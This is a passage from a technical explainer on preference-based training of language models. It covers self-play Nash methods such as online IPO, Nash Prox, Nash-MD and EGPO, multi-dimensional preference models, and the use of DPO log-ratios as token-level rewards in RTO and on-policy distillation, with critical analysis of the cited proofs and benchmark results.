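The first bracket is the two-sample advantage. It starts at $\tfrac12$ for a winning $y$ and shrinks as the policy shifts toward the winner. Replacing the probability $P(y\succ y')$ with a label $p$ adds noise but no bias, because the average of $p$ is that probability.

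This update is identical to a method that looks like supervised learning. Identity preference optimisation (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced in 2023, fits log-ratios to labelled pairs by least squares. Online IPO draws the pairs from the current policy, and its loss for one pair is

$$L = \left(\ell(y)-\ell(y') - \frac{p-\frac12}{\beta}\right)^2$$

This is the earlier regression loss on reward differences, divided by $\beta^2$ and with $p-\tfrac12$ in place of the reward gap. With the samples held fixed, its negative gradient for every pair is therefore the self-play estimate multiplied by $4/\beta$. Calandriello and colleagues showed in 2024 that the two methods agree on average. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues, 2025) points out that they also agree sample by sample, apart from the clipping in its version of self-play. The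 paper's formula for Online IPO uses the target $p/(2\beta)$, which is correct for labels of 1 and −1. With labels of 1 and 0, this target would have the same average effect as doubling $\beta$.

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5 when $y$ wins and −5 when it loses. Each pair in the cycle has an 80% favourite, so the favourite's average target is 3. The three average targets add up to 9, but the differences in log-ratio around any cycle must add up to zero, so online IPO cannot fit all three pairs. It settles at the Nash policy, where the gradients from the three pairs cancel. The targets are finite even when people agree completely, whereas the DPO loss for a pair with a unanimous winner keeps falling as the difference in log-ratio grows.

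### When does self-play converge?

A weak penalty makes the game unstable, because the best response divides win rates by $\beta$ before exponentiating them. Suppose each new policy in the example is the exact best response to the previous one. With $\beta = 1$, the policy quickly settles at 0.510, 0.275 and 0.215. With $\beta = 0.1$, the swings grow: the first best response gives A 58% of the time, the second C 67%, the third B 76% and the fourth A 87%. Policy gradients change the policy more gradually, but the best response they move it toward still shifts as the policy changes.

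Tiapkin and colleagues prove that self-play policy gradients converge if

$$\beta m \ge G^2$$

Here $G$ limits how much the policy's probabilities can change when its parameters change by a given amount. The constant $m$ sets a minimum size for the gradient when the policy is far from the Nash policy. This distance is the margin by which the best opponent can beat the policy, after penalties. With exact gradients, the margin shrinks by a constant factor per step, down to a floor set by how well the model can represent the solution. With sampled responses, the steps must shrink and the batches must grow as training goes on. For a table of logits and a single prompt, reaching a margin of $\varepsilon$ takes roughly $1/\varepsilon$ updates and $1/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons.

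Nobody knows whether the condition on $\beta$ is necessary. A similar algorithm that updates probabilities directly, rather than through a network's parameters, does not need it. In simulations with small $\beta$, however, the margin did not fall steadily. The theorem also assumes that $m$ exists, which holds for a table of logits with suitable safeguards but may not hold for a language model.

Nash Prox removes the condition by adding a second penalty. It solves a series of games, and in each one both players also pay for leaving the policy $\pi_k$ that solved the previous game. If this extra penalty has weight $\beta/\eta$, the total weight is

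$$\lambda = \beta\left(1+\frac1\eta\right)$$

Choosing a small $\eta$ makes $\lambda$ large enough for self-play to converge within each game. The extra penalty does not change the final policy, because it measures the distance between successive policies and vanishes once they stop changing. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the Nash policy shrinks by a factor of $1+\eta/2$ with each game, up to an error from solving each game only approximately. A smaller $\eta$ therefore makes each game easier to solve but requires more games.

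For language models, the practical version replaces $\pi_k$ with a moving average of the policy's weights. Its loss is the Online IPO loss with log-ratios measured partly against the reference policy and partly against this average. It needs one more copy of the model in memory than Online IPO.

Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to judge each pair of responses, then used a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to compare the resulting models. In its comparisons, Nash Prox beat Online IPO 56.3% of the time and Online DPO 53.4% of the time, with a margin of error of 1.7 points. All three methods beat the starting model more than 93% of the time.

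Online DPO's result with the language model doesn't fit the theory well. The method assumes Bradley–Terry preferences and diverged in a simulated game whose preferences no reward could fit, yet with the language model it beat Online IPO, 52.8% to 47.2%, and came close to Nash Prox. The moving average may also help for reasons unrelated to games, since a second anchor can stabilise any noisy training run. Adding the moving average to Online DPO would have tested this.

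### Choosing a different opponent

#### Nash-MD

Munos and colleagues stabilise the game by changing the opponent. In Nash-MD, the policy plays against a geometric mixture of itself and the reference policy,

$$\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y)\propto\pi(y)^{1-\alpha}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\alpha}$$

If the policy's probabilities have swung to 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 while the reference policy's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then $\alpha = 0.5$ gives an opponent with probabilities of about 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34. Playing against this more balanced opponent dampens the swings. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives ordinary self-play, while with $\alpha = 1$ the policy is trained to maximise its win rate against the fixed reference policy.

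For exact updates, they prove that the last policy's KL divergence from the Nash policy is at most $8/(\beta^2(T+1))$ after $T$ rounds. Their experiments used $\beta = 0.008$ and 10,000 training steps, which would put the bound at 12.5, too loose to be informative. They also used ordinary policy gradient steps, which the proof doesn't cover.

Those experiments trained a T5 model to summarise Reddit posts, using a preference model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows how often each version beat an RLHF baseline, first according to that preference model and then according to PaLM 2 Large, a much bigger model not used in training.

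| Reference policy's weight $\alpha$ in the opponent | Training preference model, after penalties (%) | PaLM 2 Large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 74.1 | 48.9 |
| 0.125 | 76.9 | 59.8 |
| 0.25 | 75.2 | 51.9 |
| 0.375 | 74.4 | 56.1 |
| 0.5 | 66.1 | 50.1 |
| 0.625 | 45.0 | 43.6 |
| 0.75 | 34.0 | 28.4 |
| 1 (fixed reference) | 16.7 | 14.8 |

Self-play's large lead disappeared under the independent judge, and the best mixture's lead shrank from 27 points above even to 10. Overfitting to the preference model probably explains part of this, but the first column also includes KL penalties, so the two columns don't measure quite the same thing. In the second column, the results for weights from 0.125 to 0.375 rise and fall by more than the sampling error of 2.3 points, so differences between training runs seem to matter too. Munos and colleagues warn against treating the results as a contest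 with RLHF, because the two approaches relied on different learned models.

The policy in the last row was trained specifically to beat the reference policy, yet it did so less often than the self-play policy, 94.3% against 98.3% according to PaLM 2. Munos and colleagues suspect that it exploited the preference model. But it also scored lower on its own training objective, 93.3% against 98.1%, so exploitation cannot fully explain the result. Saturation is a likely cause, because once nearly every response beats a weak opponent, the win rates are all close to one and the advantages close to zero. In self-play the opponent improves along with the policy, so the comparisons stay informative even if preferences contain no cycles.

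Nash-MD's main drawback is the compute it needs, since sampling from the mixture means running both models for each token and combining their predictions. Tiapkin and colleagues left Nash-MD out of their language model experiments because they estimated that one configuration would take about 1,000 GPU-hours.

#### Extragradient preference optimisation

Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, have the policy look one step ahead. With $\eta$ as the step size, each update has two parts:

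$$\pi_{t+1/2}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\;e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_t)}$$

$$\pi_{t+1}(y)\propto\pi_t(y)^{1-\eta\beta}\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)^{\eta\beta}\;e^{\eta P(y\succ\pi_{t+1/2})}$$

The first line takes a trial step against the current policy. The second returns to the starting point and takes the real step against the trial policy. The policy avoids much of the circling because it responds to where the opponent is heading.

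Zhou and colleagues prove that the KL divergence from the Nash policy shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\beta$ per update, and that noisy preference estimates add a constant error but don't slow convergence. The guaranteed convergence of Nash-MD is much slower. But their proof requires $\eta$ to be at most $1/(\beta+2N+1)$, where $N$ is the number of possible responses. With three possible responses and $\beta = 0.1$, the guaranteed error halves about every 49 updates. For a language model, $N$ is so large that the guaranteed progress per update is practically zero.

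EGPO can also run as gradient steps on an IPO loss, which avoids solving a separate optimisation problem in each round. To match the theory, the pairs must be sampled uniformly from all possible responses. Most of these would be gibberish, so Zhou and colleagues instead sampled from the policy at a high temperature and restricted each token to the ten most likely.

In tests with Gemma-2-2B trained on a safety dataset, EGPO's best version beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, compared with 72.9% for Nash-MD and 72.8% for a form of online IPO. It beat Nash-MD directly in 53% to 56% of comparisons, depending on the checkpoints. The same preference model was used to provide the training signal, select the checkpoints and compute these win rates. Leads this small need confirmation from an independent judge, given the self-play results under PaLM 2.

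Zhou and colleagues also see a sign of intransitive preferences in their results. Another method, magnetic preference optimisation, beat the reference policy slightly less often than Nash-MD did, but won against Nash-MD directly. The direct comparisons still rank magnetic preference optimisation first, Nash-MD second and the reference policy last, so there is no cycle. Average win rates between policies can show this pattern even if every pair of responses follows the Bradley–Terry model.

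### Preferences with several dimensions

A network that takes two responses as input must run once for every pair, which is slow for large groups. The general preference model of Zhang and colleagues (2025) processes each response once and maps it to a point in each of $k$ planes. In a single plane, one response's score against another is the product of their lengths and the sine of the angle between them. Three points spaced evenly around a circle therefore form a cycle. Multiplying their scores by 1.6 and applying the logistic function gives the 0.8 probabilities of the example.

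Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (GPRL), build this model into GRPO. For each group of responses, GPRL does the following:

1. In each plane, average a response's scores against the rest of the group.
2. Subtract the group mean and divide by the standard deviation, separately for each plane.
3. Add up the results, using weights that the preference model chooses for each prompt, and use the total as the GRPO advantage.

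With one plane and a weight of 1, this is ordinary GRPO with the average score as the reward. A monitor tracks how much of the variation between responses comes from each plane. If one plane starts to dominate, the monitor reduces that plane's weight and strengthens the KL penalty.

Dividing each plane by its own standard deviation keeps any one dimension from dominating, but it can reverse a sensible preference. Suppose one of two responses scores 0.8 higher than the other in a plane that tracks accuracy and 0.01 lower in each of two planes that track style. Summing the scores with equal weights favours the accurate response by 0.78. After standardisation, each plane contributes 1 or −1, so the accurate response gets $1-1-1 = -1$ and training makes it less likely. Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective, as it does in GRPO. Umer and colleagues write that the gradient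 stays unbiased because the advantages in a group add up to zero, but that does not follow. They also do not prove that GPRL approaches a Nash policy.

They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and evaluated it with GPT-4 Turbo, which did not provide the training signal. Length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 are against GPT-4 Turbo's own answers:

| Training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO, Bradley–Terry reward model | 41.9 |
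| GPRL, one plane | 44.2 |
| GPRL, three planes, no monitor | 52.8 |
| GPRL, three planes | 56.5 |

These gains are large, and GPRL's responses were shorter than GRPO's. Cycles probably do not explain the gains, because a single plane can already represent the cycle in the example, yet it adds only 2.3 points. A single plane handles ordinary ranking badly. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that one plane cannot represent a response that beats every member of a cycle. The extra gain from using three planes instead of one may therefore come from describing quality better and from standardising several signals separately. Two earlier self-play methods did worse with the 8-billion-parameter general preference model than with a Bradley–Terry model of the same size, which also suggests that the preference model alone does not explain the gains. The comparison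 with GRPO somewhat favours GPRL, because Umer and colleagues compared the two at the third epoch, after GRPO had passed its peak.

### Long interactions

So far each comparison has been between two complete responses. In a long interaction, comparing whole histories becomes impractical because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with length. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead compare single steps, each an action taken in some state, in a setting they call a Markov decision contest. It has states, actions and transition probabilities, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but a preference margin $M$ replaces the reward. The margin $M(z,z')$ is positive if step $z$ is better than step $z'$, and swapping the two flips its sign. A policy is optimal if its average margin over every other policy is at least zero, when one step is drawn at random from each policy's long-run behaviour.

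They prove that some optimal policy depends only on the current state, although it may have to choose actions at random. The proof assumes long-run behaviour doesn't depend on the starting state. They also show that a linear program can find an optimal policy in time polynomial in the number of states and actions, as it can for ordinary reward problems.

Their practical algorithm, hedged policy iteration, turns the contest into a sequence of ordinary reinforcement learning problems. In each round, it collects steps from the current policy and scores each one by its average margin over the others:

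$$c(z) = \mathbb{E}_{z'\sim\pi}\big[M(z,z')\big]$$

It then treats $c$ as a per-step reward, trains a critic on it and updates the policy, optionally with PPO's clipped objective. With exact updates, the largest margin by which a rival can win falls as $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds. This guarantee is for the average of the policies from all rounds, which the algorithm can recover by imitating stored samples from those rounds.

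Colaço Carr and colleagues compared hedged policy iteration with an earlier self-play method on 13 simulated robot tasks, most with up to 2,048 steps. They conclude that hedged policy iteration learns significantly more efficiently, but their summary of the evidence is weaker. In 12 of the 13 tasks, its confidence interval was either above the earlier method's or overlapped with it. Only two of the tasks tested preferences that no reward function fits, because the preferences in the other 11 were differences in reward.

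For a chatbot, the state would normally be the whole conversation so far, so the proof that a policy can ignore history adds little. The per-step reward is more useful because it gives a critic something to predict before the conversation ends. But it requires people or a model to judge isolated steps, and some preferences concern the whole conversation, such as whether a tutoring session left the student better able to work alone.

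### Do Nash policies help when preferences are nearly transitive?

If preferences contain no cycles, the Nash policy may offer little advantage over maximising the win rate against the fixed reference policy. For example, preferences among the curt, plain and polite replies follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With $\beta = 0.25$, the Nash policy gives these replies with probabilities 0.231, 0.300 and 0.468. Maximising the win rate against the reference policy gives nearly the same probabilities, 0.225, 0.319 and 0.456, without solving a game. Cycles among poor responses don't matter much either. If one response beats all the others, the Nash policy without a penalty always gives that response, regardless of the preferences among the others.

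*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language model judges on triples of long answers and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. These rates could be mostly noise, because a judge with transitive preferences can also produce many cycles by chance. If it followed the Bradley–Terry model with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and made each choice independently, it would produce cycles in 12.7% of triples. A judge that tossed a coin for each pair would produce them in 25%.

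Noise alone doesn't explain intransitive preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that language models' choices were significantly more intransitive than random errors around a single ranking would produce, for every combination of model and dataset. Statistical significance establishes that the effect exists, but not that it is large enough to change which policy is best. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) goes further and, citing earlier work, calls both aggregated human judgements and language model judges routinely intransitive.

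Huang and colleagues measure more directly how much representing cycles helps a preference model. Their model adds a cyclic term to an ordinary reward, so it can represent clear rankings and cycles at once. On RewardBench 2, a test of how well models judge responses, the version built on Gemma-2B improved on its baselines by 1.23%. It did especially well on questions with several equally good answers, but handling such ties is a different problem from handling cycles.

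The objection does not cover one case: the Bradley–Terry model can fail even when majorities rank all the responses consistently. Suppose D beats A, B and C 55% of the time each, while A beats B and C 95% of the time. The Nash policy without a penalty always gives D, because D beats every other response. But if the training data contain all four equally often, A's average win rate is 71% and D's is 54%, so a fitted reward ranks A first. A narrow majority prefers D to A, but A does far better against B and C, so it is not obvious which of the two a developer should want.

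Methods derived from Nash theory can also succeed for reasons outside that theory. Direct Nash optimisation (DNO) has a convergence proof, but Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, note that its practical version is a form of repeated DPO without that guarantee. In each round, a judge rates several responses from the policy along with one from a stronger teacher model, and the policy trains on pairs with a clear gap in ratings. Their reimplementation raised Llama 3.1 8B's length-controlled win rate against GPT-4o from 31.7% to 45.3%, with GPT-4o as teacher, training judge and final judge. When Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses during training instead, the gain under the same final judge was 62% as large. In a separate set of runs, three changes unrelated to cyclic preferences each lowered the win rate by 6 to 10 points: leaving out the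 teacher's responses, leaving out pairs from earlier rounds, and keeping only pairs that the teacher won.

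## How can a preference-trained model serve as the reward in PPO?

A DPO model can score responses with its implicit reward, $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which PPO can use in place of a reward model's score. This reward also splits into one number per token, whereas a reward model gives only one number for the complete response.

### One score per token

Log-probabilities add up over the tokens of a response, so

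$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \sum_{t}\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

The split is only useful if the individual terms mean something. *From $r$ to $Q^{\ast}$* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, April 2024) and *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, April 2024) both derive what the terms mean.

Let $s_t$ be the prompt plus the text before token $t$, and $r(s_t,y_t)$ the token's own reward. The optimal value $V^*(s_t)$ is the highest expected total of later rewards, minus KL penalties, that any policy can get from $s_t$. Choosing $y_t$ earns $r(s_t,y_t)$ and leads to $s_{t+1}$, so each choice of token is a small KL-regularised problem with $r(s_t,y_t)+V^*(s_{t+1})$ as the reward. The solution is again the reference policy reweighted by an exponential, and its normalising constant is $e^{V^*(s_t)/\beta}$, because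 the best achievable score in such a problem is $\beta\log Z$. Taking logarithms gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} = r(s_t,y_t) + V^*(s_{t+1}) - V^*(s_t)$$

Each token's score is its own reward plus the change in optimal value. When we add up the scores, the intermediate values cancel. The value after the last token is zero, so the total is the response's reward minus $V^*(x)$. That constant is the $\beta\log Z(x)$ that cancelled in the DPO loss.

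The values cancel because the token the model chooses fully determines the next state, which is the old text with that token added. If the model calls a search engine, the next state also depends on what the search returns. The score for the call then contains the average value over possible results, while the next score subtracts the value of the actual result. The total therefore differs from the response's reward by the gap between those two values.

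The right-hand side is also an advantage. It is the optimal policy's expected return after choosing the token minus its expected return before. Unlike an ordinary advantage, its average under that policy is $\beta$ times the KL divergence at that step rather than zero, because $V^*(s_t)$ already includes the KL penalty for the next token and the score does not.

To see this in the example with the student's email, suppose the curt reply is a single token, while the plain and polite replies both open with "Dear" and then need one more token. With $\beta=1$:

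| Token | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curt reply | 0.5 | 0.179 | −1.027 |
| "Dear" | 0.5 | 0.821 | 0.496 |
| Plain ending after "Dear" | 0.6 | 0.356 | −0.523 |
| Polite ending after "Dear" | 0.4 | 0.644 | 0.477 |

"Dear" has no reward of its own, but it rules out the curt reply, which raises the optimal value from 1.027 to 1.523. The scores add up to the same implicit rewards as before, −0.027 for the plain reply and 0.973 for the polite one.

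People label whole responses, so their choices cannot determine how much reward each token earned. Rafailov and colleagues show that potential-based shaping, which adds $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, leaves the preferences and the optimal policy unchanged for any function $\Phi$ that is zero at the end of a response. The log-ratios also stay the same, so they are a way of allocating credit among tokens, not a measurement of which words people liked.

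The allocation across tokens can still be sensible. Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. The scores from a DPO-trained 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model changed mainly at the two errors. This one example doesn't show how often the scores are right. *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (2025) uses the same log-ratio as an advantage function to train small models.

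### Reinforced token optimisation

Zhong and colleagues put these scores into PPO with a method called reinforced token optimisation (RTO):

1. Train a DPO model on preference pairs, starting from the reference policy, and freeze it.
2. Sample a response to each prompt in a batch from the current policy, which also starts as the reference policy.
3. Give every token the DPO model's log-ratio, multiplied by $\beta_1$.
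4. Subtract the usual KL penalty, with weight $\beta_2$, from every token.
5. Add the score of a small conventional reward model, multiplied by $\beta_3$, to the last token.
6. Run an ordinary PPO update and return to step 2.

The reward for token $t$ is therefore

$$r_t = \beta_1\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} - \beta_2\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid s_t)} + \begin{cases}\beta_3\,r(x,y) & \text{if } t \text{ is the last token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

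Zhong and colleagues add the conventional reward model to keep responses from becoming extremely long or short. Existing PPO code already accepts a reward for each token, because the KL penalty has that form, so little else has to change. In their main experiment the two pipelines compare as follows:

| Component | PPO | RTO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy and reference policy | 8 billion parameters each | The same |
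| Main reward | 8-billion reward model, at the last token | 8-billion DPO model, at every token |
| Additional reward | None | 1-billion reward model, at the last token |
| Critic | Starts from the 8-billion reward model | Starts from the 1-billion reward model |
| KL penalty weight | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| GAE $\lambda$ and clipping limit | 0.95 and 0.2 | The same |
| Policy's learning rate | $8\times10^{-7}$ | $5\times10^{-7}$ |

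RTO needs five models in memory, one more than PPO, but they have about 26 billion parameters in total, compared with 32 billion for PPO. The total is lower because RTO uses a smaller critic, which ordinary PPO could also use. The DPO model must share the policy's vocabulary because it scores the policy's tokens one at a time.

#### Results

All methods started from the same instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and used UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated model responses. The table gives win rates in per cent, with the benchmarks' corrections for length and style. SimPO is a variant of DPO without a reference policy.

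| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard, style-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 13.22 | 9.2 |
| DPO | 17.40 | 13.2 |
| SimPO | 25.46 | 14.5 |
| PPO | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| RTO | 27.00 | 20.3 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. SimPO, which needs no reinforcement learning, came within 1.5 points of RTO on AlpacaEval but clearly trailed it on Arena-Hard. When Zhong and colleagues trained on fractions of the data, RTO matched PPO's AlpacaEval result with about one eighth of the data. RTO also kept improving with more data, while PPO levelled off early.

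But the PPO baseline may have been weak. It used $\lambda = 0.95$ on responses of up to 1,024 tokens, which leaves the early tokens almost entirely dependent on the critic. In a second experiment, which used Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred RTO's summaries to PPO's 67% of the time and to DPO's 61%. But it also preferred the starting model's summaries to PPO's 59% of the time, so PPO had probably made that model worse. Each figure comes from 100 comparisons and has a margin of error of about ten points.

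### Do token scores make learning provably faster?

Zhong and colleagues support RTO with a proof about a simplified search problem, in which a learner looks for the most probable response under a strong language model $\pi^*$. Responses have $H$ tokens, each from a vocabulary of size $A$. After trying a response, the learner sees either its total log-probability or the log-probability of each token. The proof assumes that some response has a probability of at least $A^{-\xi}$, so when $\xi$ is small, at least one response has a high probability.

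A learner given only each response's total score may have to try all $A^H$ responses. With token scores, it can find where a response's running probability drops below $A^{-\xi}$ and rule out every response with that opening, since they are all even less probable. According to the paper, this reduces the number of tries needed to $A^{\min(\xi+1,\,H)}$. With two possible tokens, three positions and $\xi=1$, that is four tries instead of eight.

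The proof's counting step leaves out the length of the response. Suppose there are two possible tokens at each of ten positions, and every token in the best response has a probability of 99%. The whole response then has a probability of about 90%, so $\xi=1$ satisfies the assumption and the formula gives a bound of four tries. But the learner's first mistake could come at any of the ten positions, and each try might reveal only one of them. A correct bound is $H A^{\xi+1}$, which is still much smaller than $A^H$ for long responses.

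The proof also gives little indication of RTO's actual speed. For 100-token responses in GPT-2's vocabulary with $\xi=1$, the corrected bound is about $2.5\times10^{11}$ tries, far more than any training run could make. Ruling out openings also requires exact scores that are never positive, so that later tokens cannot make up for a bad start. RTO's log-ratios are estimates and can be positive, and PPO samples from its policy instead of eliminating openings systematically. Zhong and colleagues prove a second guarantee for a version of RTO that assumes linear rewards and deliberately underestimates them where data are scarce, but the practical algorithm does neither.

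### Where would training stop?

Without the conventional reward model, RTO's objective is the implicit reward times $\beta_1/\beta$, minus $\beta_2$ times the KL divergence. Its optimum has the familiar form:

$$\pi(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{dpo}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta_1/\beta_2}$$

If the two weights are equal, the optimum is the DPO model, where every token's reward is zero. PPO then uses all its samples to copy a model that was available at the start. RTO can only improve on the DPO model if it has a different optimum, adds other information or benefits from incomplete optimisation.

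The next table gives the optimum for the three replies when the DPO model has reached $\pi^*$ for $\beta=1$.

| $\beta_1/\beta_2$ | Curt | Plain | Polite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (reference policy) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 | 0.325 | 0.322 | 0.353 |
| 1 (DPO model) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.529 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.163 | 0.801 |
| 5 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.990 |

A ratio of $k$ has the same effect as dividing the original $\beta$ by $k$. In the summarisation experiment, Zhong and colleagues used weights of 0.1 and 0.05, a ratio of 2, and their listed settings include no conventional reward model. On UltraFeedback they used 0.05 and 0.01, a ratio of 5. Their DPO model had $\beta=0.1$, so the implicit reward alone would lead to the same optimum as DPO with $\beta=0.02$. Retraining DPO with a smaller $\beta$ is therefore a natural comparison, and it takes much less compute than PPO.

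Several methods that Rafailov and colleagues discuss skip training and instead apply the ratio to each next-token distribution during generation. This gives a slightly different policy. With a ratio of 2, the three replies get probabilities of 0.045, 0.161 and 0.794, because the adjustment to "Dear" doesn't take into account that a polite ending has also become more likely.

#### Evidence from distillation

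The same argument applies to on-policy distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher on responses that the student samples. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning beyond Teacher*, rewrite the student's objective by adding and subtracting $\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$:

$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{T}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{T}}(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right] - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

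This is RTO's objective with equal weights and the teacher $\pi_{\mathrm{T}}$ in place of the DPO model. Experiments with other ratios of the two weights used a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, and the teacher was the same model after GRPO training on mathematics. The teacher averaged 46.0% on four sets of contest problems. Equal weights gave 46.5%, about the same as the teacher, and a ratio of 1.25 gave 48.0%. Another 100 steps of GRPO raised the teacher only to 46.9%. A ratio of 1.5 sometimes made training unstable and lowered accuracy, and responses grew longer as the ratio rose.

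*Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) runs this method as a baseline with the same ratio of 1.25. The baseline uses each token's weighted difference of log-ratios directly as the advantage, so it needs no critic, but a token gets no credit for its effect on later tokens.

In *Extreme Region Policy Distillation*, Chen, Wang and Yan (2026) ask what such a reward can add when the teacher and student have the same starting model and data. They trained a 4-billion-parameter teacher with a close relative of DPO that needs no pairs and instead fits the teacher's log-ratio to labels of correct and incorrect answers. The teacher scored 61.0% on one mathematics contest, up from 56.0% for the starting model. They then trained a student from the same starting model with PPO's clipped loss. With $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{T}}/\pi)$ as the reward, the equal-weight case, the student reached 61.2%. With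 $\log(\pi_{\mathrm{T}}/\pi_{\mathrm{old}})$, which stays fixed as the policy changes, it reached 65.1% after 10 steps and 63.8% after 16.

The fixed ratio has no penalty to stop the student at the teacher, so the student went further in the same direction. But when Chen and colleagues reduced the teacher's $\beta$ from 0.01 to 0.001, the teacher reached 67.6%, and its student did not surpass it. As with the three replies, going beyond the teacher had much the same effect as training the teacher with a weaker penalty. The student could still match the stronger teacher while staying closer to the starting model.

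Chen and colleagues also found that the reward can be useful even when the model in the numerator performs poorly. They trained one teacher until its average over five mathematics benchmarks fell from 68.5% to 36.4%. They then took the log-ratio of this teacher to a checkpoint from early in its training, when it had been making correct answers less likely. Training the original model with that log-ratio as the reward raised its average to 71.1%. This can work because the reward depends on the difference between the two models.

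The two models in the ratio can also differ in size from the policy. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) describes Direct-OPD, which trains a larger model using the ratio between a small model's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning. The optimum is then the larger model's starting distribution multiplied by a power of the ratio, so equal weights no longer return the small model. Yang and colleagues trained a small student from a larger teacher and got better results when the denominator was the teacher's earlier version rather than the student. By the same logic, a DPO model's scores should be measured against the model its training started from.

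#### The risk of a high ratio

A high ratio is dangerous because it magnifies the largest log-ratios most. Suppose the reference policy gives an odd token a probability of 0.001% and the DPO model gives it 0.1%. The token's probability at the optimum is 0.3% at a ratio of 1.25, 9% at 2, and more than 99.99% at 5. Such outliers could easily be errors, a problem that *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines.

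Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *$D^2$-OPD*, show that this can happen even when the scores are accurate on average under the teacher, because rare tokens hardly affect the average. They limit the KL divergence between the target and the teacher at each token position. With a limit of 0.1, their bound guarantees that a token with a teacher probability of 0.001 has a target probability of at most 11.5%, however large its log-ratio. When distilling an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model into a 4-billion-parameter base model, their method averaged 47.19% on three sets of contest problems, 9.45 points above the best alternative. The method also changes the direction of the extrapolation and the loss, so the limit accounts for only part of this gain.

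RTO's ratio of 5 is far above the 1.5 that already caused problems for Yang and colleagues. It may have been tolerable because RTO made only one pass through the data and because the conventional reward model also influenced the result.

### Where does RTO's gain come from?

Unlike DPO, RTO uses a second reward model, trains on samples from the current policy, and gives a reward for every token. Zhong and colleagues ran three variants on UltraFeedback that help separate the effects of these changes. DDPO gives the whole reward at the last token, and Semi-RTO gives it at the end of each sentence. RS-PPO keeps the token scores but subtracts their sum at the last token, so the total reward comes from the small reward model alone.

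| Method | Source of the total reward | When it arrives | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 8-billion reward model | Last token | 19.47 | 16.2 |
| DDPO | DPO model and 1-billion reward model | Last token | 21.09 | 13.1 |
| Semi-RTO | DPO model and 1-billion reward model | End of each sentence | 23.77 | 19.0 |
| RTO | DPO model and 1-billion reward model | Every token | 27.00 | 20.3 |
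| RS-PPO | 1-billion reward model | Every token | 27.52 | 19.2 |

#### Denser credit

For any complete response, DDPO and RTO give the same total reward, so they have the same optimum. RTO nevertheless scored 5.9 points higher than DDPO on AlpacaEval and 7.2 points higher on Arena-Hard. RS-PPO did about as well as RTO, although the DPO model contributed nothing to its total reward. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the DPO model helps mainly by shaping the reward, and these results support that conclusion.

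The formula for GAE helps explain why. Let $\Phi(s_t)$ be the sum of the DPO model's weighted scores before token $t$, set to zero once the response is complete. Spreading the reward over the tokens adds $\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)$ to each token's reward, which turns the temporal-difference residual (with $\gamma=1$) into

$$\delta_t = r_t + \big[V(s_{t+1})+\Phi(s_{t+1})\big] - \big[V(s_t)+\Phi(s_t)\big]$$

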